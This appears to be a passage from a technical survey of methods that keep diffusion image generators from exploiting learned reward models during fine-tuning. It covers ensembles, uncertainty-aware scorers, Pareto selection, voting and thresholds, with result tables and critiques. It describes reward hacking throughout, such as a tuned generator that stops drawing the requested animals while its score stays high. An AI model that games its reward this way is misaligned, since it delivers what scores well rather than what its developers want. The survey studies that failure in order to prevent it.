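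The worst-case rule was tested early on images, with retrained copies of the reward model, in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced BRAID, a method for developers who have a fixed set of rated examples and can't collect more, and also applied it to DNA and RNA design.

One version of BRAID resamples the rated examples several times and trains a reward model on each sample. It uses the lowest score as the reward and also includes a KL penalty in training. Another version uses one reward model and lowers its score more as an image's features become less like those in the data.

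Uehara and colleagues want both penalties because they guard against different errors. The KL penalty keeps the generator to images that the reference model could make, but the rated examples may cover only some of these. For instance, a scorer trained on photographs might badly overrate a cartoon octopus that the reference model could easily generate. The cautious reward is meant for such cases. But it doesn't use what the reference model has learned about natural images, so it can't reliably rule out pictures that aren't plausible images.

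They also prove a guarantee. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the trained scorer and ĝ a bound on its error, so that |r̂ − r| ≤ ĝ for every image the reference model can make. The cautious reward r̂ − ĝ then lies between r − 2ĝ and r. Let J(p) be the expected true reward of a generator p minus its KL penalty, and let Ĵ(p) be the same quantity with the cautious reward. If p̂ maximizes Ĵ, then for any other generator π:

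J(p̂) ≥ Ĵ(p̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) ≥ J(π) − 2·E_π[ĝ]

The tuned generator can therefore be worse than π by at most twice the scorer's average error bound on π's images. If good images resemble the rated examples, this gap is small.

It is hard to find a lower bound on the true reward that holds for every image. BRAID uses the minimum of the copies' scores as r̂ − ĝ, but this minimum exceeds the true reward whenever all the copies overrate an image.

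For the image test, Uehara and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on prompts such as "cat" and "dog". The training data were 255,490 images from AVA, a collection of photographs rated for their looks. They replaced the human ratings with scores from the LAION aesthetic predictor, which served as the true reward. Their scorer was a small network on CLIP features, made simpler than the LAION predictor so that it couldn't reproduce that predictor's scores exactly. The worst-case rule used four copies of the scorer trained on resampled data. To tune the image model, they backpropagated the reward's gradient through the denoising steps.

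Because the LAION predictor ignores the prompt, the researchers asked LLaVA, a vision-language model, whether each image contained the prompted object, and scored the image 0 if it didn't. LLaVA's answers matched human judgements perfectly on a set of animal images. The check shows how training on a single copy went wrong, even with the same KL penalty as BRAID. The last column here is the average over images that passed the check.

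| Generator | Images without the prompted object | Average score | Average score if the object is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0 of 400 | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| Single scorer, checkpoint 1 | 0 of 400 | 6.23 | 6.23 |
| Single scorer, checkpoint 2 | 0 of 400 | 6.87 | 6.87 |
| Single scorer, checkpoint 3 | 50 of 400 | 6.48 | 7.41 |
| Single scorer, checkpoint 4 | 389 of 400 | 0.20 | 7.27 |

Between checkpoints 2 and 4, the generator almost stopped drawing the requested animals. The few images that passed the check still scored well, so the problem would not have shown up in the raw aesthetic score.

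Both versions of BRAID achieved higher checked scores than the single-scorer baseline. The researchers used a limited number of true scores to decide when to stop each method, so the baseline could be stopped before it collapsed. Every method kept the KL penalty, so the experiment supports adding a cautious reward to a KL penalty but doesn't test the cautious reward alone.

The test's larger weakness is that all four copies use the same CLIP features as the LAION predictor that supplies the true reward, so the copies and the predictor can share errors. The LLaVA check covers only whether the object is present, so it would miss a generator that drew the same dog every time. The paper reports no separate measure of diversity.

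*Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) also trains resampled copies, but uses their disagreement to encourage exploration rather than caution. The method is for developers who can collect new ratings during tuning, because rating an unfamiliar image improves the scorer. Without new ratings, developers could not correct the scorer if it overrated a bad image.

*Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) trains scorers on different parts of the data and gives a reward of zero whenever the standard deviation of their scores exceeds a threshold. It uses this reward to tune a model that designs image-generation pipelines, not the image generator itself, so it doesn't show how the rule would affect the images from a generator trained with it.

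### A variance penalty on ImageReward and PickScore

The closest test of a variance penalty on different public scorers comes from Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*. Their method, TextNorm, first puts the scores on a common scale. For a prompt x₀ such as "two dogs", a language model writes similar prompts with different meanings, such as "three dogs". The scorer r then rates the same image y against all of them, and the new score is

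s = exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) / Σ_j exp(r(x_j, y)/τ)

where the sum includes the original prompt and τ controls how sharply the scores separate. An image scores close to 1 only if it fits its own prompt much better than the alternatives. Kim and colleagues apply this to ImageReward and PickScore, average the two results, and for some types of prompt subtract λ times their variance.

This penalty is mild. The variance of two scores a and b is (a − b)²/4, so at λ = 1, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 give a reward of 0.66, compared with an average of 0.70 and a minimum of 0.50. Because both scores lie between 0 and 1, raising either one never lowers the reward at λ = 1, which avoids the main objection to variance penalties on different scorers.

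To test the scores, the researchers collected human labels for 27,500 images from 550 prompts. They measured how often a scorer rated a matching image above a non-matching one for the same prompt. PickScore did so 76.4% of the time alone and 78.0% with the contrasting prompts. Adding an ensemble with the variance penalty raised this to 82.2%. This step also added ImageReward, so the penalty may account for little of the gain.

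They then tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 on 30 prompts, using either supervised tuning or DDPO. For supervised tuning, they generated 100 images per prompt and trained on the ten with the highest scores. Three annotators compared sets of four images from the tuned generators.

With supervised tuning, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on text alignment as it lost, with similar image quality. With DDPO, its advantage in alignment was larger, but image quality suffered. Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because the labels used to set TextNorm's parameters mainly concerned alignment, and DDPO optimizes more strongly. Both scorers learned from overall preferences, but TextNorm rewards an image for fitting its prompt better than it fits similar prompts. Poor image quality may lower all those scores together, in which case the rescaling largely removes quality from the reward,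 and a penalty on disagreement can't restore it.

The human evaluation compared TextNorm with the untuned generator and with ImageReward and PickScore used separately. TextNorm used a plain average for prompts that combine two objects and the variance penalty for the rest, so we can't tell from the human results whether the penalty improved on averaging.

### Disagreement as a trigger for the KL penalty

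Disagreement can also decide where to apply the KL penalty. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, train on one main reward and use two other scorers to look for suspicious images. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* lists this method as the uncertainty-based remedy for reward hacking. It works as follows:

1. The generator makes a batch of images, and GRPO computes their advantages from the main reward alone.
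2. For each scorer, a program calculates an image's win rate w, the share of the batch that it outscores.
3. The image's uncertainty is U = w(main reward) − mean of w(aesthetic predictor) and w(ImageReward).
4. The tenth of the images with the highest U receive a KL penalty. The others receive none.

Suppose an image outscores 90% of the batch on the main reward, 20% on the aesthetic predictor and 30% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, so it probably receives the penalty. An image that ranks low on the main reward and high on the other two has negative uncertainty and isn't penalized. The penalized image keeps its advantage, but the penalty pulls the generator back towards the reference model on the denoising steps that produced it.

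He and colleagues interpret a high U as a sign that the main reward is unreliable, but U can also be high when the main reward is correct, as when an image contains exactly the requested objects but is ugly. In such cases, the gate protects image quality more than it detects scorer error. This happens especially late in training on GenEval, when many images in a batch get full marks. Their win rates on the main reward are then equal, so the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward alone determine which of them are most suspect.

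The share of penalized images starts at 10% and changes with the batch's average U. By the formula, this average depends on tied scores, not on how much the scorers disagree. If no scores are tied, every scorer's average win rate is almost exactly one half, and the average U is zero. Ties on the main reward lower the average U. In practice, the share stayed near 10%.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator after 100 update steps, or sooner if the KL distance passes a threshold. This keeps the penalty from holding back training, but the penalty then limits only how fast the generator changes, so the generator can still end up far from the original.

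The last component rewards variety directly. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with DINOv3, a newer version of the DINO features. A good image with a near-copy in the group therefore gets an advantage close to zero. Negative advantages stay unchanged, so being unusual doesn't help a bad image.

He et al. tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on either GenEval or text-rendering accuracy. The table gives results on both tasks, with held-out measures on a separate set of 200 prompts. "No std" means training without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

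| Training | Steps | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | HPSv3 | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 0.63 | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| **Trained on GenEval** | | | | | | | | |
| GRPO, no KL | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, no KL, no std | 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 4.91 | 0.79 | 15.91 |
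| GRPO, β = 0.01, no std | 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 24.95 |
| **Trained on text accuracy** | | | | | | | | |
| GRPO, no KL | 600 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 4.67 | 0.61 | 18.15 |
| GRPO, no KL, no std | 600 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 4.88 | 0.68 | 19.37 |
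| GRPO, β = 0.01, no std | 600 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 600 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 5.03 | 0.87 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 5.07 | 0.92 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 5.02 | 0.87 | 21.03 |

On GenEval, the gated penalty and moving reference together prevented about 63% of the fall in HPSv3 and 70% of the fall in diversity, with no loss of GenEval accuracy. Some exploitation remained, since HPSv3 still fell from 9.70 to 8.61. HPSv3 and PickScore are better evidence than the other measures because they play no part in training. He et al. also count the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen measures, but the method uses both to select which images to penalize.

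A KL penalty on every image preserved image quality better. With β = 0.01, HPSv3 and PickScore ended above their starting values and diversity hardly changed. But the model learned more slowly, reaching 81% GenEval accuracy after 2,000 steps. In the *Flow-GRPO* experiments, a model trained with a penalty on every image reached 95%, so GARDO's advantage over this simpler method is mainly speed. A developer who can train for longer might not need the extra scorers.

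The experiments don't show how much of that advantage comes from disagreement. The gated penalty and the moving reference are always used together, and the table has no run that penalizes a random tenth of the images. If penalizing random images worked nearly as well, the benefit would come from penalizing less often and moving the reference rather than from finding suspicious images. He and colleagues do show flagged images with high main rewards and very low scores on other measures, so the gate finds at least some of the images it should penalize.

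On GenEval, diversity rose above its original level only with the separate diversity term, from 19.98 to 24.95. The HPSv3 score also rose, which suggests that the extra variety wasn't just broken images. But He and colleagues measured diversity with DINOv3 features, which the training bonus also uses, so part of the increase could come from exploiting DINOv3. A different measure, such as DreamSim, would have been a fairer test.

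Between 600 and 1,400 steps on the text task, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3, PickScore, GenEval accuracy and diversity all fell slightly. This hints that the moving reference lets the generator drift over time, since nothing in the method ties the generator to its starting point.

Image quality and diversity diverged more sharply with a different training algorithm. He and colleagues added GARDO to the DiffusionNFT method and trained on GenEval for 400 steps. GenEval accuracy reached 95%, and HPSv3 rose from 9.70 to 12.17. But diversity fell by a third, from 21.84 to 14.57, a loss that the held-out quality scores did not reflect. Plain DiffusionNFT did worse on both measures, with diversity falling to 11.78 and HPSv3 to 5.66.

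Two smaller experiments tested exploration. In the first, a toy problem with several high-reward regions, training with a weak KL penalty found only some of the regions. Training with the diversity term alone found them all, including one that the reference model rarely sampled. In the second, He and colleagues trained a generator to draw one to nine objects and then asked it for ten. The generator trained with GARDO drew the right number 38% of the time, compared with 28% for GRPO without a KL penalty and 1% for the untuned generator. For eleven objects, the figures were 18%, 15% and 1%.

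On FLUX, with HPSv2 as the main reward, GARDO learned faster than GRPO with a KL penalty applied to every image, and it did better on held-out scorers.

The paper makes one direct comparison between GARDO and a weighted sum of the same scorers, in which a generator was trained with no KL penalty on 0.8 × text accuracy + 0.1 × aesthetic score + 0.1 × ImageReward. Text accuracy rose much more slowly with the weighted sum than with GARDO. This is unsurprising, because the generator had to improve on three rewards at once, and *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports a similar slowdown on each reward when training on three together. He and colleagues give only learning curves for this comparison, with no held-out scores or diversity for the weighted-sum run, so we can't tell from it which method makes better images.

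### Scorers that estimate their own uncertainty

An ensemble takes more compute to run than one scorer, so some researchers train a single scorer to predict its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) does this for language models. Its scorer outputs a distribution instead of a single number, and training subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the mean score.

*Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents SURE-LRM, a reward model that scores noisy latents instead of finished images. It extends DiNa-LRM (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*), which is designed to assign more uncertainty to noisier latents. DiNa-LRM assigns the same uncertainty to all images at one noise level, even though one may already show a clear dog while another is still a blur. SURE-LRM adds a variance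 that depends on the particular latent and prompt.

It learns this variance from ordinary choices between two images, without any labels for confidence. If the scorer gives the preferred image a mean μ₊ and variance v₊, and the other image μ₋ and v₋, the predicted probability of the human choice is

Φ((μ₊ − μ₋) / √(v₊ + v₋))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the means differ by 1. If the scorer has the order right, a total variance of 1 gives the human choice a probability of 84%, and a larger variance would lower it. If the order is wrong, the probability is 16%, and raising the total variance to 4 increases it to 31%. Training therefore lowers the variance on pairs that the scorer ranks correctly and raises it on pairs that it gets wrong.

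The scorer could exploit this by predicting high variance for every image, so Li and colleagues penalize large variances. Without the penalty, average accuracy on four preference tests fell from 73.5% to 68.7%. The formula also uses only the sum of the two images' variances, so a single comparison can't show which image caused the uncertainty. The scorer has to learn this from patterns across many pairs.

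SURE-REFL tunes a generator by scoring latents at selected denoising steps and passing each gradient back through one step. It calculates each image's reliability as 1/√variance. Images with reliability above the batch average at the same step get extra weight, up to a cap, and the rest get a base weight. No gradient passes through the variance, so the generator can't raise its reward by making the scorer look more confident.

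SURE-REFL is gentler than an uncertainty-penalized reward because it only gives uncertain scores less weight. Subtracting uncertainty from the reward pushes the generator away from unfamiliar images, which can itself reduce variety. With SURE-REFL, if the base weight is above zero, an uncertain image with an inflated mean score still pulls the generator in the wrong direction, but less strongly than one with a confident score.

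SURE-LRM's uncertainty estimates give some indication of which rankings are correct. On 2,000 pairs, it ranked 79.4% correctly overall and 90.1% in the half with the lowest variance, which implies about 69% in the other half. Li and colleagues caution that the scorer had seen these pairs in training, so the figures may overstate its accuracy.

SURE-REFL was then used to tune three generators and compared with four other methods. It had the best score in eight of nine comparisons on HPSv2.1, ImageReward and PickScore. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it raised HPSv2.1 from 0.289 to 0.338, while DiNa-LRM reached 0.315. During training with DiNa-LRM, the DiNa-LRM reward eventually rose while the score from HPSv3, a held-out scorer, fell. With SURE-REFL, the training reward and HPSv3 rose together for longer.

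That comparison changes both the scorer and the weighting. SURE-LRM is more accurate than DiNa-LRM even without its variances (73.5% against 71.5% on the four preference tests), so a better mean score could explain part of the delay. The main results also include no measure of diversity.

A single scorer's predicted variance may also be unreliable on images unlike its training data, and tuning moves the generator towards such images. The variance reflects the kinds of pairs that the scorer ranked wrongly in training, and training doesn't force it to rise on unfamiliar images. Retrained copies of the scorer are more likely to disagree on them, because the data don't determine how each copy should extrapolate. Li and colleagues leave the reliability of their estimates under this kind of shift to future work.

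## What is gained by keeping the scorers separate during training?

A weighted sum lets a generator make up for a loss on one scorer with a gain on another. Suppose one image scores 0.6 for looks and 0.6 for matching the prompt, while a second image for the same prompt scores 0.9 and 0.4. With equal weights the totals are 1.2 and 1.3, so training favours the second image although it matches the prompt less well. Changing the weights changes how much gain is needed to offset a given loss, but any positive weights allow some trades of this kind.

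Some methods keep the scores separate for longer, using Pareto dominance, voting, minimum thresholds, extra inputs or separately tuned generators. They often balance the scorers somewhat better than a plain sum does, but the margins tend to be small, and several of the methods still add the scores together at a later step.

### What Pareto dominance adds

Image P dominates image Q if P scores at least as high as Q on every scorer and higher on at least one. Neither image in the example above dominates the other, so a rule based on dominance does not rank one above the other. Images that no other candidate dominates are Pareto-optimal, and together they form the Pareto front.

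The Pareto front can include balanced images that no weighted sum would choose. If three images score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), none dominates another, so all three can be on the front. A sum with weights w and 1 − w gives the third image 0.45, while the better of the other two always gets at least 0.5. Losing the balanced image matters when every picture has to be acceptable on both scorers. This problem isn't visible in average scores, because a generator that alternates between the first two images averages 0.5 on each scorer and so appears better than one that always makes the balanced image.

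Dominance becomes less informative as the number of scorers grows. With four unrelated scorers, there is only a one in eight chance that one of two random images dominates the other. In a group of 16 images, an average of about 3.4 are on the Pareto front with two unrelated scorers, 6.5 with three and 9.5 with four. Fewer images are on the front when the scorers' rankings are more similar.

The front also gives little protection when a generator exploits a single scorer. Barring ties, the image with the highest score on any one scorer is on the front, however badly it does on the others. In the earlier example with three images and four scorers, the sound image A doesn't dominate image B, which exploited one scorer. Image C, which exploited all four, dominates A.

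### Learning from the best and worst images in a group

*Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses Pareto selection in reinforcement learning for image generators. In each batch, the method learns from the images that no other image in the batch dominates, so the developer doesn't have to set weights for the rewards. The researchers wanted to avoid setting weights because a simple combination of rewards can over-optimize some while others get worse.

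*POCA* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) extended the idea to GRPO and to images that contain written text. Its three rewards are text accuracy, CLIPScore and HPS-v2.1. The generator makes 16 images for each prompt, and the method selects those that no other image dominates and those that dominate no other. The rest get an advantage of zero. The selected images keep an advantage calculated from all the rewards together, so a combined score still affects how strongly each one influences training.

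The second part of POCA is a curriculum that orders the prompts from easy to hard. Training runs in three stages. At the start of each stage, the current generator makes several images per prompt, and their average text accuracy determines the prompt's difficulty. Easy prompts fall from 60% of the first stage to 10% of the last, while hard prompts rise from 10% to 30%.

Fan and colleagues tuned AnyText, a generator designed to write text in images, and compared several ways of using the same rewards. The table gives their results on English text.

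| Training | Text accuracy | CLIPScore | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned AnyText | 0.7041 | 0.8827 | 0.2624 |
| GRPO on an equal-weight sum | 0.7246 | 0.8970 | 0.2708 |
| Non-dominated images only, as in *Parrot* | 0.7227 | 0.8990 | 0.2710 |
| Images that dominate no other | 0.7274 | 0.9019 | 0.2712 |
| Both sets | 0.7378 | 0.8996 | 0.2700 |
| Both sets and the curriculum (POCA) | 0.7651 | 0.8985 | 0.2694 |

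Learning only from the non-dominated images gave nearly the same results as the weighted sum. Learning from both the non-dominated and dominated images raised text accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the sum, and ordering the prompts in a curriculum added another 2.7. HPS fell slightly with each change. Most of POCA's gain in text accuracy therefore came from the order of the prompts, which has little to do with keeping the scorers separate. A developer could probably use the same curriculum with a weighted sum.

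### Choosing training pairs by front or by vote

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model to favor the preferred image in each pair more strongly than the reference model does. With several scorers, the scorers may disagree about which image to prefer.

Several of the researchers behind *Parrot* took up this question in CaPO. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, generated 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts and converted every score into an estimated win rate:

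R(x_i) = average over j ≠ i of σ(r(x_i) − r(x_j))

This is one scorer's estimate of the probability that image i would beat another image for the same prompt. It lies between 0 and 1 for every scorer, and any constant a scorer adds to all its scores for a prompt cancels out. CaPO then removes duplicates between the upper and lower Pareto fronts and draws the preferred image from the upper front and the rejected image from the lower one.

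CaPO's training target reintroduces the average, because the generator learns to match the difference between the two images' average win rates. An image from the upper front need not dominate one from the lower front. If the first has win rates of 0.9 and 0.2 and the second has 0.1 and 0.3, the target is still a clear preference for the first, even though it has the lower win rate on the second scorer.

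Lee and colleagues used three scorers: MPS for overall preference, VQAScore for how well the image matches the prompt, and VILA for visual appeal. They compared pairs from the fronts with pairs made of the images with the highest and lowest summed scores. They also tested a rewarded soup, which averages the weights of generators that were each tuned on one scorer.

| Generator | Method | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
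|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | Untuned | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 |
| | Sum | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.258 |
| | Rewarded soup | 11.44 | 0.835 | 6.259 |
| | Pareto fronts | 11.66 | 0.839 | 6.340 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Untuned | 13.39 | 0.908 | 5.793 |
| | Sum | 13.56 | 0.912 | 5.833 |
| | Rewarded soup | 13.60 | 0.911 | 5.896 |
| | Pareto fronts | 13.58 | 0.914 | 5.943 |

Selecting from the fronts beat summing the scores on all three scorers for both generators, but those scorers also supplied the training signal. On the GenEval object test, which was not used for training, CaPO with front selection raised Stable Diffusion XL from 0.55 to 0.59 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 0.68 to 0.71. People noticed less of a difference, preferring the tuned images in 54.5% and 53.5% of comparisons with the untuned generators, and in 52.0% of comparisons with a generator trained by DPO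 on human choices. With 200 prompts and five raters each, the last figure is hard to distinguish from an even split.

*BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Pareto front with a vote. For each existing pair of images, HPS, CLIPScore, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor each vote for one, and DPO treats the majority's choice as the preferred image. Like ranks, votes avoid the problem of scale but ignore how much higher each scorer rates one image than the other, so image B would beat the sound image A by three votes to one.

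Tamboli and colleagues argue that voting avoids cancellation, where two scorers disagree and their updates add up to nothing. However, their formula takes the sign of the summed votes, which is zero for a tie, so a tied vote gives no update either. If four scorers voted at random, 37.5% of pairs would tie. Voting does change the effect of a three-to-one split. Adding one DPO loss per scorer would push the generator towards a 75% preference for the winner, whereas training on the vote would keep increasing that preference as if the scorers had been unanimous.

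Researchers tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with several kinds of labels. For each prompt and scorer, they compared the best of five images from the tuned generator with the best of five from the original.

| Source of the preference labels | HPS wins | CLIPScore wins | PickScore wins | Aesthetic wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS only | 89.9% | 49.5% | 56.9% | 14.5% |
| CLIPScore only | 11.5% | 57.9% | 58.9% | 63.3% |
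| PickScore only | 80.5% | 58.3% | 43.8% | 47.8% |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7% | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Sum of z-scores | 84.3% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| Majority vote | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

The vote did best overall, but some of these figures are puzzling. Training on PickScore's labels lowered PickScore more often than it raised it, and the vote improved CLIPScore far more often than labels from CLIPScore alone did. Differences between runs may account for much of this, because the average scores barely moved and win rates count even a tiny improvement as a full win. HPS rose by about 0.28 standard deviations, CLIPScore and the aesthetic score by less than 0.2, and PickScore by about 0.02.

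BalancedDPO also resets the reference model to the current generator every 100 steps. Without the resets, voting won only 47.1% of comparisons on PickScore and 63.0% on HPS, both below standard DPO on human labels. Only voting and resets together gave the large win rates, so the two seem to depend on each other.

### Minimum thresholds

A developer may care about one quality most and simply want the others to stay acceptable. The corresponding problem is to maximize the average of R₁ while keeping the average of R₂ at or above a threshold τ. A standard way to solve it is to train on

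R₁ + μ·(R₂ − τ)

and adjust μ along the way. The program raises μ while the average of R₂ is below τ and lowers it, though never below zero, once the average is above. At any moment the reward is an ordinary weighted sum, but the weight adapts until the generator meets the threshold. This has an advantage against exploitation, because a generator that comfortably exceeds τ has no reason to push that scorer further.

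Thresholds need scores with a meaningful absolute level, which preference scorers don't provide unless the developer sets their arbitrary constants. A threshold on the average also lets excellent images make up for very bad ones. A threshold for each image prevents that, for example by giving zero reward to any image that scores below τ. But if every image in a GRPO group scores below τ, all the rewards are equal and the generator learns nothing from that prompt.

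The harmonic mean is a gentler version of the same idea, since one low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.63 and a harmonic mean of 0.25. Fan and colleagues tested it as a reward on AnyText and got a text accuracy of 0.7400, a CLIPScore of 0.9029 and an HPS of 0.2678. The first two figures are slightly higher than those for Pareto selection without the curriculum, and the third is lower. A single score that penalizes weak spots may therefore work about as well as sorting images by dominance.

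### Giving the scores to the generator as inputs

The methods so far all fix the trade-off between rewards during training, whereas conditioning lets the developer choose it at generation time. *MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge et al., 2025) trains a generator from the start with several reward scores as inputs alongside the prompt. The generator learns what images with different combinations of scores look like, and the developer then requests high scores when generating images.

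Ideally, a generator conditioned on scores reproduces the part of its training data that has the requested scores. It gets no reward for exceeding them, so its training encourages exploiting a scorer's errors less than tuning to maximize the score does. Conditioning doesn't correct the scorers, though. If a scorer overrates heavily saturated photographs in the training data, a request for a high score will favour those photographs. The generator also has few examples to learn from when the requested combination of scores is rare in the data.

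Dufour and colleagues report that MIRO speeds up training and achieves leading results on GenEval, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. A later test suggests that the benefit depends on the data. *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025) applied MIRO to a generator trained only on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. GenEval rose by 5 points and ImageReward from −0.12 to 0.29, smaller gains than in the original experiments. CutMix, which combines parts of different training images, helped more on its own than MIRO did.

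### Averaging the weights of separate generators

Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, keep the scorers separate throughout training. The developer tunes one copy of the generator on each scorer, starting each copy from the same weights, and then averages the copies' weights. Changing the proportions of the average changes the trade-off between scorers without further training.

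For small changes to the weights, the effects roughly add up, so on each scorer an equal mixture of three copies gets about a third of the improvement from the copy trained on it, plus a third of the side effects of the other two. Plain averaging also shrinks the overall change. The average of three equally large changes in unrelated directions is only about 58% as large as each one. Lee and colleagues therefore used spherical interpolation, which preserves the size of the change, and found that it worked slightly better.

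Their soup, an average of the specialist copies, kept most of each copy's gain. On Stable Diffusion XL, the copy tuned on VILA beat the untuned generator in 83.1% of comparisons on that scorer, and the soup did so in 77.6%. For MPS, the figures were 61.1% and 59.4%. But if one copy has learned to exploit its scorer, averaging brings part of that damage into the soup.

### Pareto-guided optimal transport

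The most elaborate method combines Pareto fronts with the removal of unreliable scorers. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, start from the observation that prompts differ in how high an acceptable image can score. Many gradient methods nevertheless minimize the same loss for every prompt:

C − Σ w_k·R_k(x)

Here C is a constant for the highest possible total score. Suppose acceptable images for some prompt can score at most S, which is below C. When the generator reaches S, the loss is still positive, so training continues to push the score up. Only unacceptable images score higher, so the generator moves towards them. Ba and colleagues conclude that a single global target causes the generator to exploit the scorers on such prompts, whether there is one scorer or several.

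However, the value of C can't be the cause, because a constant has no gradient and changing it leaves every update the same. The underlying problem is that the loss always rewards a higher score, with no stopping point. Setting a target for each prompt and using a loss that measures the distance to it provides one.

To find these targets, the method generates 50 images per prompt before training and computes the Pareto front of their scores. During training, it takes the new images that the front dominates and moves their scores towards it by optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. Suppose two images score (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1), and the front consists of (0.4, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.4). The squared distance from the first image to the first target is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45, and to the second it is 0.65. Transport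 therefore mostly sends each image to the target that is higher on the reward where the image already scores better, whereas a single averaged target would pull both towards (0.65, 0.65). The gradient of the total distance passes back through the scorers to the generator.

Ba and colleagues also distinguish strong scorers from weak ones by how often each scorer picks the image that people preferred. CLIP did so 60.30% of the time, HPS 72.88%, ICT 87.58% and HP 88.47%. ICT measures how much of the prompt appears in the image, and HP predicts human preference. These two strong scorers and one of the two datasets in the test come from earlier work by some of the same researchers, so the comparison may favour ICT and HP.

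Training to raise one score can also lower others. When Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP alone for 400 steps, the CLIP score rose by 7.27% and ICT by 6.16%, but HPS fell by 2.78% and HP by 4.38%.

Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checks sample images for the damage each scorer typically causes, such as pixelated textures for CLIP and oversaturation or vertical stripes for HPS. If it finds any, the program drops the responsible scorer and returns to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. In the main run, the program dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600.

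At step 800, training switched to an online phase that used only ICT and HP. Each image then moved towards the newly generated images that dominated it, so the targets could rise beyond the original front. Transport makes little difference in this phase because a single starting point has only one possible plan, which spreads it over all its targets. With equally weighted targets, the gradient pulls the image towards their average.

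### Joint domination and joint collapse

Ba and colleagues evaluate the result with two measures. The joint domination rate (JDR) is the share of images that score higher on every scorer than the untuned generator's image for the same prompt. The joint collapse rate (JCR) is the share that score lower on every scorer. This use of "collapse" is unrelated to variety, which neither rate measures. A generator that repeated one excellent picture for each prompt could therefore have a perfect JDR and a JCR of zero.

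If tuning were equally likely to raise or lower each score, independently of the others, JDR would be 25% with two scorers and about 6% with four. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, a four-step generator. The ratios refer to ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS, in that order.

| Training | JDR, ICT and HP | JDR, all four | JCR, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.15% | 13.73% | 4.11% |
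| Weighted sum, 2:3:2:3 | 28.31% | 13.42% | 2.57% |
| Rewarded soup, 1:1:1:1 | 27.02% | 11.15% | 3.74% |
| Prompt-specific bounds, combined by weighted sum | 29.84% | 13.66% | 3.49% |
| Fronts and transport, no scorer removed | 34.07% | 7.35% | 7.23% |
| Fronts and transport, weak scorers removed | 38.54% | 14.89% | 4.29% |
| Full method with the online phase | 47.98% | 17.10% | 2.39% |

The full method has the best result in every column, but only about one image in six improved on all four scorers. On CLIP, the tuned generator won only 43.63% of comparisons with the untuned one, so it did worse on one of the scorers the method is meant to balance.

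The intermediate rows don't support the idea that a global target is the main cause of exploitation. Replacing the global target with prompt-specific bounds barely changed the weighted sum's results. Fronts and transport with all four scorers had the table's worst JDR and JCR when measured on all four. Removing the weak scorers raised that JDR from 7.35% to 14.89%. These results are consistent with *Strong Reward Only*, which presents a similar framework and concludes that using several rewards doesn't in itself prevent exploitation and that the scorers' reliability is critical.

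Of the alternatives to the full method, training on HP alone did best on ICT and HP, beating every weighted sum and soup. Its reported JDR of 36.15% looks too low, because the generator improved 52.45% of images on ICT and 90.26% on HP, so at least 42.71% must have improved on both. Unless the figures come from different sets of images, one of them is wrong, and the full method's 11.8-point lead in JDR might be no more than 5.3 points.

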